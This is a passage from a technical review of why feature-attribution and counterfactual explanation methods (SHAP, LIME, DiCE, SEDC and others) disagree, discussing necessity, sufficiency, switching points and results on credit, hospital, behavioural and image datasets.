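Even a single method can explain the same prediction differently from one run to the next. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on each prediction. Between runs they changed only the background sample, the 100 rows of data from which SHAP takes replacement values for missing features. SHAP's official tutorials commonly use a sample of this size. When a model confidently rejected one applicant in the German Credit dataset, the first run gave the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. The second gave savings, current account status and credit history.

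Two runs of one method should agree much more closely than random rankings do, so Hwang and colleagues set a stricter threshold for counting such differences as large. They generated noisy copies of a common ranking, varied the amount of noise, and used the smallest average distance between copies as the threshold. For a neural network designed for tabular data, the top three features of two runs differed by more than this threshold in 28 per cent of comparisons on German Credit and 49 per cent on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. But differences between the raw scores almost never exceeded the corresponding threshold. When several features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reorder them, which counts as disagreement under every rank-based metric.

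Even the top-ranked feature sometimes changed between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed between two runs in 43 per cent of comparisons. On German Credit, the usual top feature stayed first in about 96 per cent of runs. Some of the variation may come from the random choice of coalitions, which the software did not allow to be fully controlled, rather than from the background sample. A comparison between KernelSHAP and another method that uses a single run of each would count all of this variation as disagreement between the methods. The convergence checks by Krishna and colleagues guard against the variation caused by too few samples, but a bank that runs SHAP once with the tutorial settings does not have that protection.

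## Do highly scored features decide the outcome?

Mothilal and colleagues compared explanations with each other and also tested them against the model. For each of the features that LIME and SHAP scored highest, they searched for inputs with a different outcome, first by changing only that feature and then by changing only the others.

### When a feature causes a prediction

The test builds on the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which asks what caused one particular event. Here the event is a prediction, and the candidate causes are the values of the features. Mothilal and colleagues illustrate the theory with a model of three features, each of which is 0 or 1:

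f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = I(0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5)

The function I equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), the sum is 0.6, so the output is 1. Changing only x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2 and flips the output to 0. Changing only x₂ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.5, so the output stays 1. Changing both x₂ and x₃ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.4 and flips the output to 0.

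A feature value is a but-for cause if changing it alone would change the outcome. At (1, 1, 1), x₁ = 1 is a but-for cause and x₂ = 1 is not. But x₂ still has some influence, which the broader notion of an actual cause captures. A feature value is an actual cause if the other features can be set so that the outcome stays the same with that value and changes without it. With x₃ set to 0, the output is 1 when x₂ is 1 and 0 when x₂ is 0, so x₂ = 1 is an actual cause. By symmetry, so is x₃ = 1.

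Since almost every feature of a realistic model causes the outcome in some setting, Mothilal and colleagues turn the yes-or-no question into two probabilities. Necessity is how often changing a feature alone changes the model's outcome. Sufficiency is how far keeping a feature fixed preserves the outcome while the others vary. For a feature xⱼ with value a and an outcome y*:

necessity α = Pr(changing xⱼ alone changes the outcome | xⱼ = a, y = y*)

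sufficiency β = Pr(y = y* | xⱼ set to a)

If all eight inputs of the example are equally likely, the values are as follows. The last column gives the Shapley values for the baseline (0, 0, 0).

| Feature value | Flips the output at (1, 1, 1) alone | Necessity | Sufficiency | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | yes | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| x₂ = 1 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| x₃ = 1 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

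Three inputs produce an output of 1, and x₁ is decisive in all of them. Two of the three have x₂ = 1, but x₂ is decisive only in (1, 1, 0). No single feature is fully sufficient, because even x₁ contributes only 0.4 of the 0.5 needed for an output of 1.

### Which property does each method measure?

Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods focus on necessity, while LIME and SHAP focus on sufficiency, which would explain why the two groups disagree. A counterfactual method makes the smallest change that alters the outcome, much as the definition of a but-for cause requires. LIME compares outputs with and without a feature while the other features vary, and SHAP averages over coalitions of the other features, so both are closer to β, the measure of sufficiency.

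For LIME, the match depends on how it weights the altered copies of the input. If it gives all eight inputs of the example equal weight, its coefficients are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which equal the difference in β between having each feature and lacking it. But LIME normally gives more weight to copies close to the original. As the weights get steeper, the coefficients approach 1, 0 and 0, which is each feature's necessity at (1, 1, 1). In *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) likewise found that the choice of neighbourhood influences how well the rankings of explanation methods align with either property.

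SHAP mixes the two. Mothilal and colleagues use a second model, I(0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5), whose features can take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1) the output is 1. Changing x₁ alone flips it for any value below about 0.89, and changing x₂ alone flips it for any value below 0.5. Let v(S) be the probability that the output is 1 when the features in S stay at 1 and the others vary. Then the Shapley value of x₁ is

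φ₁ = ½·[v({x₁}) − v(∅)] + ½·[v({x₁, x₂}) − v({x₂})]

The first bracket is x₁'s sufficiency, 0.50, minus the 0.03 probability of the outcome when nothing is fixed. The second is x₁'s necessity, the 0.89 drop in probability when only x₁ varies. The Shapley value is the average of the two brackets, about 0.68. For x₂ the brackets are 0.08 and 0.50, which gives 0.29, most of it from necessity. With d features, these two terms each have a weight of 1/d, and the remaining weight goes to coalitions of intermediate size.

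| Explanation of the output at (1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, baseline from the training data | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| SHAP, median baseline | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Share of DiCE counterfactuals that change the feature | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Share of Wachter counterfactuals that change the feature | 1.0 | 0.975 |

The first two rows follow from the model's formula, and Mothilal and colleagues report the remaining scores. The median baseline gives x₂ a score of zero by coincidence. With x₁ at 1 and x₂ at its median of 0.5, the sum is exactly 0.5, so x₁ seems sufficient to produce the outcome by itself. If the median of x₂ were slightly lower, both features would score 0.5.

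In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) prove a compatible general result. They show that v(S) measures the sufficiency of a set of features, so a Shapley value is the average sufficiency that a feature adds to a set. This average includes what the feature adds when every other feature is already in place, which is the necessity term above. They also compared SHAP's top features with the most sufficient set of the same size that their own search could find, on 50 German Credit inputs and 25 emails. SHAP's sets were less sufficient at every size tested. This is expected because their search optimises sufficiency, but it confirms that SHAP's top features need not be the most sufficient.

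Counterfactuals do not show which features are necessary either. Watson and colleagues describe a counterfactual as the smallest change that is sufficient for a different outcome. If it changes several features, it shows that they can alter the outcome together, but perhaps none of them can do so alone, as with x₂ and x₃ at (1, 1, 1). It also shows only that particular new values change the outcome. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reserves the term "necessary reasons" for feature values whose replacement changes the class whatever the new values are, and finds that some predictions have none.

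Some evidence suggests that attributions lean towards sufficiency in practice. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, tested Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based SHAP method and two other attribution methods on brain scans and photographs of smiling faces. Many of the methods found small sets of pixels that preserved the prediction, but none found small sets whose removal brought the output down to its baseline level. One reason may be that when a brain had several haemorrhages, one or two were enough to preserve the prediction. A sufficient set could therefore leave out the others, while a necessary set had to cover them all. Bringing the output down to baseline is a more demanding test of necessity than flipping one decision, and the tests used only 20 scans and 100 faces.

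### Measuring both with restricted counterfactuals

To measure necessity and sufficiency on real models, Mothilal and colleagues needed a way to generate counterfactuals. They used two. The first is the method of Wachter and colleagues, which looks for the input c that minimises

yloss(f(c), y) + λ₁ · dist(c, x)

Here y is the desired outcome, and yloss is a penalty that grows as the model's output for c gets further from y. The second term penalises distance from the original input x, and λ₁ determines how much distance matters. Each run gives one counterfactual, so Mothilal and colleagues restarted the search from random points to get more, though this can produce the same counterfactual repeatedly.

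The second method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), looks for n counterfactuals at once by minimising

(1/n) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/n) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, cₙ)

The first two terms average Wachter's penalties over the n counterfactuals. The third rewards differences among the counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 for both methods and λ₂ to 1.

They then restricted what the search could change. To measure the necessity of a feature, they let it change only that feature and requested n counterfactuals for each of N inputs:

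necessity = (unique, valid counterfactuals found) / (n · N)

A counterfactual is valid if it gets the other outcome. For sufficiency they did the reverse, holding the feature fixed and letting everything else change:

sufficiency = (success rate with all features free) − (success rate with this feature fixed)

A feature is sufficient by this measure if fixing its value prevents the search from finding counterfactuals. The measure subtracts the search's success rate with the feature fixed from its success rate with no features fixed, so failures that would have happened anyway don't count toward the feature's sufficiency.

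These measurements are stricter than the probabilities they estimate. In the three-feature model, x₁ preserves the outcome in three of the four settings of the other features, so β is 3/4. But a search that holds x₁ fixed can still find the counterfactual (1, 0, 0), so the measured sufficiency is 0 when the search generates one counterfactual per input. The search checks whether the outcome can change at all, which is close to the strict test in formal logic. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) contrasts that test with Shapley values, which average the model's output over the free features.

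Measured necessity is capped for features with few possible values. A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative value, so when the search requests eight unique counterfactuals, its measured necessity can be at most 1/8. The results for a single counterfactual per input are therefore the easiest to interpret.

### Results on incomes and loans

Mothilal and colleagues tested 200 inputs from each of three datasets, requesting between one and eight counterfactuals per input. Adult-Income has 8 features from the 1994 US census, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. LendingClub has 8 features of loans from an American peer-to-peer lender, used to predict repayment. German-Credit has 20 features. LIME and KernelSHAP provided the explanations, and the search for counterfactuals either changed or held fixed the feature that each method ranked first, second or third.

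In German-Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50 per cent, and their necessity was often below 30 per cent. Changing the other 17 features together almost always produced the requested counterfactuals. The pattern in Adult-Income was similar but weaker. Sufficiency was near zero in both datasets, because the search succeeded about as often with any one of the top features fixed as with none fixed.

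LendingClub was different because of one feature, the loan grade. The company assigns each loan one of seven grades based on the borrower's credit score and other factors, so the grade summarises much of the information needed for the prediction. LIME ranked it first for 98 per cent of the inputs and SHAP for 73 per cent. Changing LIME's top feature alone almost always produced a counterfactual when only one was requested. The success rate dropped quickly as the number requested rose, partly because a seven-level grade has only six alternatives and can supply at most six of eight counterfactuals. Even the grade's sufficiency, as measured with DiCE, stayed below 20 per cent. Wachter's method gave higher values when more than one counterfactual was requested, because it had difficulty finding several different ones.

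These findings are weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than they first appear, because seventeen features that can change together have a large advantage over one that must change alone. Allowing all of the top three to change raised their necessity, though still not to 100 per cent when the search requested more than one counterfactual. A comparison with single features from further down the ranking would be fairer. Within the top three, necessity generally fell from the first feature to the third, as it should if the rankings are informative. The one exception was LIME's second feature in Adult-Income, usually education. The low sufficiency likewise shows that no single feature could prevent the outcome from changing, which is unsurprising in a model with 20 inputs. Still, a high score does not mean that changing the feature would have changed the decision. The switching point, the number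 of features that must be removed in ranked order before the predicted class changes, tests a ranking without requiring the first feature to change the prediction by itself.

Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) later repeated the exercise more simply in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, changing feature values directly instead of searching for counterfactuals. Their four models predicted whether drilling sites contained oil or gas. For two of them, a naive Bayes classifier and a weighted vote of the other three models, the second-ranked feature was more necessary than the first under both LIME and SHAP. The two results are hardly independent, because naive Bayes has five of the seven votes. SHAP's ranking matched the order of sufficiency for all four models, which is consistent with the idea that SHAP scores reflect sufficiency more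 than necessity. However, Chowdhury and colleagues gave each feature its average score over the whole dataset, so their test provides little evidence about whether a ranking was right for a particular site.

The distinction also matters for large language models that explain their own decisions. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) asked models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to choose one of 13 financial advisers for each of 100 invented clients and to name the three client details that most influenced the choice. To measure necessity, the researchers replaced one detail with a very different value and checked whether the choice changed. To measure sufficiency, they blanked out the other 17 details and checked whether it stayed the same. The order in which the models named the three details had an average rank correlation of about 0.35 with each measure.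 In 58 per cent of answers, an unnamed detail scored higher than the weakest named one. Picking three of the 18 details at random would do worse, so the explanations contained some information.

When the details a model named were ranked by necessity and by sufficiency, the two rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35. No single ranking can match both when they differ that much. In a second task, rating the risk of prompts, the correlation was higher, at 0.38 to 0.87.

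### Counting how often a feature changes

Counterfactuals can also be used to score features. Mothilal and colleagues generated a set of counterfactuals for an input and scored each feature by the share of counterfactuals that changed its value. They averaged the scores over sets of different sizes, from one counterfactual to eight. They call the scores DiCE-FA or WachterCF-FA, depending on the method used to find the counterfactuals.

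In German-Credit, DiCE most often changed the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of people the applicant supports. These were its top two features for 98 per cent of inputs, but LIME ranked them 13th and 18th. Wachter's method most often changed the credit amount, which LIME ranked 16th. The correlation between DiCE's average scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 for every number of counterfactuals, and it became negative as that number increased. Wachter's scores correlated moderately with those of LIME and SHAP, and less with DiCE's. In LendingClub, all the methods gave the grade a high score, so their scores correlated well.

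LIME's and SHAP's average scores correlated strongly in Adult-Income and LendingClub and less strongly in German-Credit, but the two methods ranked features differently for individual inputs. In Adult-Income, LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher than SHAP did, while SHAP ranked work class, race and occupation higher. Mothilal and colleagues found these differences using paired t-tests, which check whether a feature's average difference in rank is zero. The tests would miss disagreements that cancel out across people, so they may understate how often two explanations of the same prediction differ.

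How often counterfactuals change a feature can differ greatly from how necessary that feature is, though Mothilal and colleagues derive the score by treating frequency as necessity. The count includes every change in a successful counterfactual, even one that contributed nothing to the result. In the second toy model, DiCE changed x₂ in 97 per cent of its counterfactuals, but only half of x₂'s possible values would flip the output on their own.

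Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, worked out when this matters. They first made the two kinds of score comparable. For the SHAP scores, they used counterfactuals as the baseline and explained the model's yes-or-no decision instead of its numerical score. For the frequency scores, they gave each feature 1/c when a counterfactual changes c features, so that the credit always adds up to 1.

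Even then, the scores can differ. In the three-feature model, going from (1, 1, 1) to the counterfactual (0, 0, 0) changes all three features, so each has a frequency score of 1/3, while the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The counterfactual changes more features than it needs to, since restoring x₂ to 1 would not bring back the original decision. Albini and colleagues call a counterfactual maximally sparse if restoring any of the changed features, singly or together, brings back the original decision. They prove that the two scores are identical whenever all the counterfactuals are maximally sparse.

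The Shapley calculation starts from the counterfactual and restores the features in random order. Under maximal sparsity, the first changed feature restored reverses the decision and gets all the credit, and later ones add nothing. Each of the c changed features is equally likely to be restored first, so each gets 1/c. The example has two maximally sparse counterfactuals. For (0, 1, 1), both methods give scores of 1, 0 and 0, and for (1, 0, 0), both give 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The average scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

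The theorem does not make ordinary SHAP interchangeable with DiCE's frequencies. None of its conditions held in the experiments by Mothilal and colleagues, who used raw counts, a median baseline and counterfactuals that were not guaranteed to be sparse.

Albini and colleagues also measured the effect of sparsity by comparing feature rankings before and after removing unneeded changes from the counterfactuals. Across Adult, LendingClub and a dataset of home-equity loans, Kendall's τ between the two rankings ranged from 0.03, which is almost no relation, to 0.77 for frequency scores, and from 0.43 to 0.84 for SHAP scores. Their starting counterfactuals were the 100 nearest cases in the data with the other outcome, and real people differ in many ways unrelated to the decision. DiCE and Wachter's method penalise distance, so the effect on them may be smaller.

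Mothilal and colleagues suggest that, in the German-Credit result, DiCE reveals alternative sets of necessary features that LIME and SHAP rank low. But some of the changes to existing credits and dependants may have been superfluous, with the diversity term rewarding them for making the counterfactuals differ. Restoring each changed value and running the model again would show whether that change was necessary.

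### The hospital case

For a more realistic test, Mothilal and colleagues used a neural network that predicts whether a patient in an emergency department will be admitted to hospital. The network uses 222 features: 13 from triage, 9 demographic ones such as race and gender, and 200 yes-or-no features for the patient's complaints. Its precision and recall are both 0.81. The researchers explained 200 predictions with LIME, SHAP and DiCE-FA.

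LIME's and SHAP's scores had almost no correlation. The methods also differed in their average rankings of feature groups. DiCE put triage features first, SHAP put demographic features first, and LIME favoured the complaints. An auditor who used only LIME might conclude that the model is fair, because it appears to rely more on medical complaints than on demographic details. An auditor who used SHAP or DiCE would have reason to ask why demographic details matter. As Mothilal and colleagues note, such details can be legitimate signals in health care, so a high score does not prove discrimination.

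In the necessity test, changing LIME's third-ranked feature unexpectedly produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about 26 per cent of cases, that third feature was the Emergency Severity Index, the triage nurse's rating of urgency. DiCE ranked the index among its top ten features for more than 60 per cent of patients. SHAP's top three features were in the expected order. Sufficiency was again near zero for both LIME and SHAP.

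Mothilal and colleagues interpret such differences as a sign that the methods are complementary. They argue that the methods should be used together, because a person who wants recourse needs to know which changes would alter the decision, while someone else may want to know what supports the present one. The toy models support this view, since x₂ can flip the output even when it has little sufficiency. The argument explains why attributions and counterfactuals disagree, but not why LIME and SHAP, which are supposed to measure the same property, have almost no correlation on the hospital data, or why DiCE and Wachter's method choose different features in German-Credit. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that both families of methods are sensitive to implementation details.

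The choice of baseline probably accounts for much of the hospital result. To save computing time, Mothilal and colleagues gave SHAP a single baseline made up of each feature's median. If fewer than half of the patients have a given complaint, its median is 0. For a patient without that complaint, the feature matches the baseline, so its Shapley value is exactly 0, however much the model relies on the complaint's absence. Most patients have only a few of the 200 complaints, which would explain why SHAP's scores for complaints were mostly close to zero while LIME's varied. Mothilal and colleagues also gave tied features the largest rank number in the tie, which pushed complaints with a score of zero to the bottom of SHAP's ranking and made the demographic features look more important by comparison. Using a sample of real patients as the baseline could change SHAP's result on the fairness question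 for the same model and patients.

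## How do counterfactuals built from LIME and SHAP compare with a direct search?

Removing the few top-ranked features together may change a decision even if removing the first one alone does not. *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to turn LIME's and SHAP's rankings into counterfactual explanations, and compares them with those from an algorithm that searches for counterfactuals directly.

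### Counterfactuals for films, likes and words

A dataset of the films people have watched has one feature for every film. Some datasets of this kind have more than 100,000 features, nearly all of them zero for any one person. Text data is similar, with one feature for every word in the vocabulary. Ramon and colleagues call the nonzero features "active". They excluded the search method of Wachter and colleagues because it cannot handle so many yes-or-no features.

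In such data, a counterfactual explanation is a set of active features whose removal changes the predicted class. A model might classify a user called Sam as male because he watched *Die Hard*, *Taxi Driver* and *Mission: Impossible*. If these three films were missing from his history, the model would no longer do so. Let A be the set of active features of an input x, and C the model's classification. A set E is a counterfactual explanation if

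1. E ⊆ A
2. C(x without E) ≠ C(x)
3. no smaller set within E also changes the class

Removing a feature means setting it to zero, so zero is the baseline. A set that meets the third condition is maximally sparse, or irreducible, but a different set with fewer features may also change the class. Ramon and colleagues looked for the smallest set that changes the class.

A complete search would find the smallest counterfactual by trying every single feature, then every pair, every set of three and so on. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019), the study's preprint, shows why this is impractical. For a user who had watched 34 films, the smallest counterfactual contained six. Finding it took 117 minutes, because there are about 1.7 million ways to choose up to six films from 34. For a user with 151 active features, the program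 ran out of memory after the fourth round, which has more than 20 million sets of four to check.

### Three shortcuts

SEDC, which David Martens and Foster Provost published in 2014 to explain document classifications, is a best-first search:

1. Remove each active feature by itself and run the model. If the class changes, stop.
2. Otherwise, take the set whose removal lowered the score most, and try adding each of the remaining active features to it.
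3. Repeat step 2, always extending the best set that has not yet been extended, until the class changes or the search reaches its limit.

If SEDC never has to go back to an earlier set, it finds a six-film explanation for the user with 34 films after 34 + 33 + 32 + 31 + 30 + 29 = 189 runs of the model. SEDC always finds the smallest set for a linear model, because removing a given feature lowers the score by the same amount regardless of which features have already been removed. This is not guaranteed for nonlinear models.

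Ramon and colleagues introduced LIME-C and SHAP-C, two algorithms that start from a feature attribution. The algorithms rank the active features from highest score to lowest and remove them one after another until the predicted class changes. The number of features removed by then is the switching point. Ramon and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic because a counterfactual need not consist of the highest-scoring features.

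A small example shows how a ranking can lead to a larger set than necessary. Suppose that a model scores Sam's history as

f = 8 · max(*Die Hard*, *Mission: Impossible*) + 3 · *Taxi Driver*

where each film is 1 if he watched it and 0 if not. The two action films are interchangeable, so the second adds nothing to the first. The Shapley values are 4 for each action film and 3 for *Taxi Driver*, and LIME's coefficients are the same if it weights all altered copies equally.

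| Films removed | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 11 |
| *Die Hard* or *Mission: Impossible* | 11 |
| *Taxi Driver* | 8 |
| *Taxi Driver* and one action film | 8 |
| both action films | 3 |
| all three | 0 |

If the model predicts "male" for scores of 9 or more, SEDC stops after its first round, with *Taxi Driver* alone as its explanation. SHAP-C removes both action films before the class changes. Its explanation is irreducible, but it is twice as large as SEDC's and shares no films with it.

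If the threshold is 5, SHAP-C does better because it again returns the two action films, which are now the smallest possible set. SEDC first picks *Taxi Driver*, the only film whose removal on its own lowers the score, then adds one action film to no effect, and ends up removing all three. SHAP-C's ranking is the same in both cases because Shapley values explain the score, which does not depend on the threshold.

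### Results on 13 datasets

Ramon and colleagues used ten behavioural datasets and three text datasets. The tasks included detecting fraud, recognising newsgroup messages about atheism, and predicting people's gender from films, Facebook likes or data from the dating site LibimSeTi. They trained a linear and a nonlinear model on each dataset and explained up to 300 predictions of the rarer class. An explanation could contain at most 30 features and take at most five minutes to compute. SEDC could extend at most 50 sets, while LIME and SHAP used 5,000 altered copies of each input.

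On the linear models, each algorithm explained at least 97 per cent of the predictions on average. The median switching points were identical on 12 of the 13 datasets. The exception was the Facebook data, where the median was three features removed for SEDC and four for the other two. This close agreement is expected, because LIME and SHAP should approximately recover each feature's contribution to a linear model's prediction, and removing the features with the largest contributions first is the best strategy.

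The nonlinear models produced larger differences. These are the datasets with the most informative results:

| Dataset, nonlinear model | Average active features | Predictions explained, % (SEDC / LIME-C / SHAP-C) | Median switching point (SEDC / LIME-C / SHAP-C / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 85 | 70 / 94 / 90 | 4.5 / 4 / 4.4 / 9.5 |
| LibimSeTi | 227 | 77 / 91 / 90 | 2.5 / 3 / 3 / 22 |
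| YahooMovies | 25 | 99 / 100 / 100 | 1 / 2 / 2 / 4 |
| TaFeng (shopping) | 37 | 93 / 100 / 100 | 2 / 2 / 2 / 6 |
| Fraud | 14 | 100 / 100 / 75 | 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Flickr | 3 | 29 / 29 / 29 | 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 |

No algorithm was best on every dataset. SEDC found smaller sets on YahooMovies and LibimSeTi, and larger ones on Facebook. On the other ten datasets, the medians were equal. The gap on LibimSeTi was much smaller in the journal version than in the preprint, where the medians were 2 for SEDC, 4.2 for LIME-C and 5 for SHAP-C.

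SEDC succeeded significantly less often than at least one of the other two algorithms on five of the 13 datasets. Ramon and colleagues attribute this to the limit of 50 extensions. In some nonlinear models, removing any single feature leaves the score unchanged, as with the two action films, so SEDC has to continue from an arbitrary feature and may use up its extensions on bad choices. The failures also make its switching points look better than they are, because the medians include only predictions that every algorithm explained. On Facebook, they omit the 30 per cent that SEDC could not explain, which were probably the harder ones.

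On the Fraud data, SHAP-C explained only 82 per cent of predictions for the linear model and 75 per cent for the nonlinear one. In the failed cases every SHAP score was zero, so there was no ranking to follow. According to the preprint, these were the inputs with more than 12 active features. Twelve features have 4,096 combinations, which a sample of 5,000 can cover, but thirteen have 8,192. Increasing the sample to 7,000 raised the success rate to up to 100 per cent. Ramon and colleagues suspect that the rarity of fraud in the data also contributed to the failures.

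The low success rate on Flickr has a different cause. With about three active features per user, SEDC can try practically every combination, so for most users there was probably no set of features whose removal would change the class.

As a benchmark, Ramon and colleagues removed features in random order, keeping a removal only if it lowered the score. On the nonlinear LibimSeTi model, this took a median of 22 features, compared with 2.5 to 3 for the three algorithms. LIME's and SHAP's rankings therefore contain information about which features support a prediction. Random removal did as well as the algorithms on three datasets. Two of these, Flickr and an e-commerce dataset, have only two or three active features per user. On the third, Fraud, the comparison left out the larger inputs because SHAP-C had failed on them.

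SEDC was usually the fastest, with a median time below one second on every dataset. But its time depends on how many features it has to remove, and it ranged from 0 to 212 seconds in the preprint's experiments. LIME-C and SHAP-C always finished within nine seconds because their sample size is fixed in advance.

The switching point measures how many features an explanation contains, not which ones. If either of two films would change the class on its own, SEDC might return one and LIME-C the other, and both would have a switching point of 1. The equal medians are therefore not evidence that the algorithms choose the same features. They do suggest showing only as many features of a LIME or SHAP ranking as it takes to change the class.

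### The same comparison on images

*Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (Vermeire and Martens, 2020) adapts SEDC to images. It divides each image into segments and removes a segment by, for example, filling it with the image's average colour. In a photograph of a chihuahua, replacing two segments near the nose changed the prediction to "French bulldog". Over three runs, LIME's top two segments always included part of the cheek, but the second segment varied. SHAP's top segments included the nose in the first run, part of an eye in the second and the forehead in the third.

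They then ran each method ten times on each of 100 cat pictures, giving LIME and SHAP as many segments as SEDC had needed. They measured stability as the number of segments that appear in all ten explanations of a picture, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

| 100 pictures of cats | SEDC | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| Explanations whose removal changes the class | 100% | 49% | 62% |
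| Average time | 2.8 s | 26.1 s | 34.8 s |

SEDC's two perfect results follow from its design, since it involves no randomness and stops only when the class changes. In roughly half of LIME's explanations and almost two fifths of SHAP's, removing the top segments left the class unchanged, even though removing a different set of the same size would have changed it. These explanations must have differed from SEDC's in at least one segment. Some of the failures may be due to sampling noise, because LIME and SHAP used only 1,000 altered copies, the number in their tutorials.

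Vermeire and Martens also tested whether SEDC's own explanations contained unnecessary segments. Of the 100 explanations, 96 were irreducible and two were not. The remaining two, with 16 and 23 segments, had too many subsets to check within 15 seconds.

### Do counterfactual algorithms agree with each other?

SEDC is one of many counterfactual algorithms, which can disagree with each other as well as with LIME and SHAP. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) compared ten of them, along with SHAP and Anchors (a method that produces if-then rules), on 40 tabular datasets. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each dataset and explained 200 predictions per model.

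In one example, a model predicts that a 26-year-old woman earns less than $50,000 a year. Two versions of NICE, an algorithm that starts from the most similar person in the training data with the other outcome, changed only her capital gains, from 0 to 8,614. DiCE raised her capital gains to 28,533 and her age to 50. SEDC changed six features, including her sex, marital status and education, and another algorithm found no counterfactual.

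All of these counterfactuals are valid, and Brughmans and colleagues worry more about who chooses among them. A lender whose model relies on sex could show the applicant an explanation that leaves it out. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, likewise found that ten algorithms gave widely different explanations for a single applicant in an Australian credit dataset.

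Brughmans and colleagues measured this freedom of choice by counting the features that at least one algorithm left out of its explanation and those that at least one included. On average, someone choosing among all ten algorithms could leave out any one of 99.6 per cent of the features, and could include any one of 62 per cent for the random forest and 63 per cent for the neural network.

The first figure is weak evidence of disagreement, because a feature is unavoidable only if all ten algorithms change it. Failed searches also seem to count as explanations that change no features, so a single failure makes every feature avoidable. The GeCo algorithm changed 74 per cent of the features on average, more than the 62 per cent that all ten algorithms changed between them. Both averages can be right only if GeCo often returned nothing and its 74 per cent leaves out those cases.

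Brughmans and colleagues compared the algorithms in pairs, calculating the share of one method's features that were missing from the other's explanation. Similar algorithms largely agreed. The share was below 5 per cent for two that both return the most similar real case with the other outcome. But SEDC's explanations omitted 71 per cent of the features that DiCE changed for the random forest, and 76 per cent of those it changed for the neural network.

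The same table compares SEDC with SHAP, which the study by Ramon and colleagues could not do. Of the features that SEDC changed, 58 per cent were missing from SHAP's top seven for the random forest and 71 per cent for the neural network. Seven features drawn at random from each dataset would miss about 51 per cent on average, so the overlap was no better than chance. SHAP may have done poorly because its sample size was only 50, against 5,000 in the earlier study. Its lists also seem to have had fewer than seven features on some small datasets, which would raise the share of features missed by chance.

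Krishna and colleagues reported complete feature agreement at k = 7 on COMPAS, but that dataset has only seven features, so any two methods would have agreed completely. Brughmans and colleagues cite this result to suggest that counterfactual algorithms may disagree more than feature attributions do, but it doesn't support that comparison.

A newer benchmark, *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), compares the quality of counterfactuals instead of their overlap. It tested 14 algorithms on 18 datasets with the same models, data splits and metrics, and none was best on every criterion. Among the algorithms that explain single predictions, DiCE changed the fewest features, while CADEX stayed closest to the original input. PPCEF and CCHVAE produced counterfactuals that looked more like real data. Average running times ranged from under one second to 474 seconds. A user who wants the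 fewest changed features would therefore choose a different algorithm from one who wants the most realistic counterfactual. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that results differ most widely between algorithms that optimise different criteria.

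## Why do the methods disagree?

In the two-feature loan model, the attribution methods disagreed because their definitions differ. Han and colleagues trace this kind of disagreement among eight methods to a common source. The eight are the six methods that Krishna and colleagues compared, plus occlusion and C-LIME, a variant of LIME for numerical features.

### Eight methods as linear approximations

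Each of the eight methods replaces the model f near an input x₀ with a linear function g. It makes altered copies of the input using random noise ξ and looks for the g that fits the model best on those copies:

g* = the g that minimises E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here E is the average over the noise, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g fits. The weights of g* are the explanation. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, meaning which altered copies they make and how much each copy counts. They also differ in their loss. Some compare the outputs of f and g, and others compare their slopes.

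| Method | Altered copies of the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | normally distributed noise added to every feature | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | the same | slopes |
| Gradient | the same, with the noise shrinking to nothing | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | all features multiplied by one random number between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Gradient × input | the same, with the number approaching 1 | slopes |
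| LIME | each feature kept or set to zero, copies near the original counting more | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | each feature kept or set to zero, with the Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time set to zero | drops in output |

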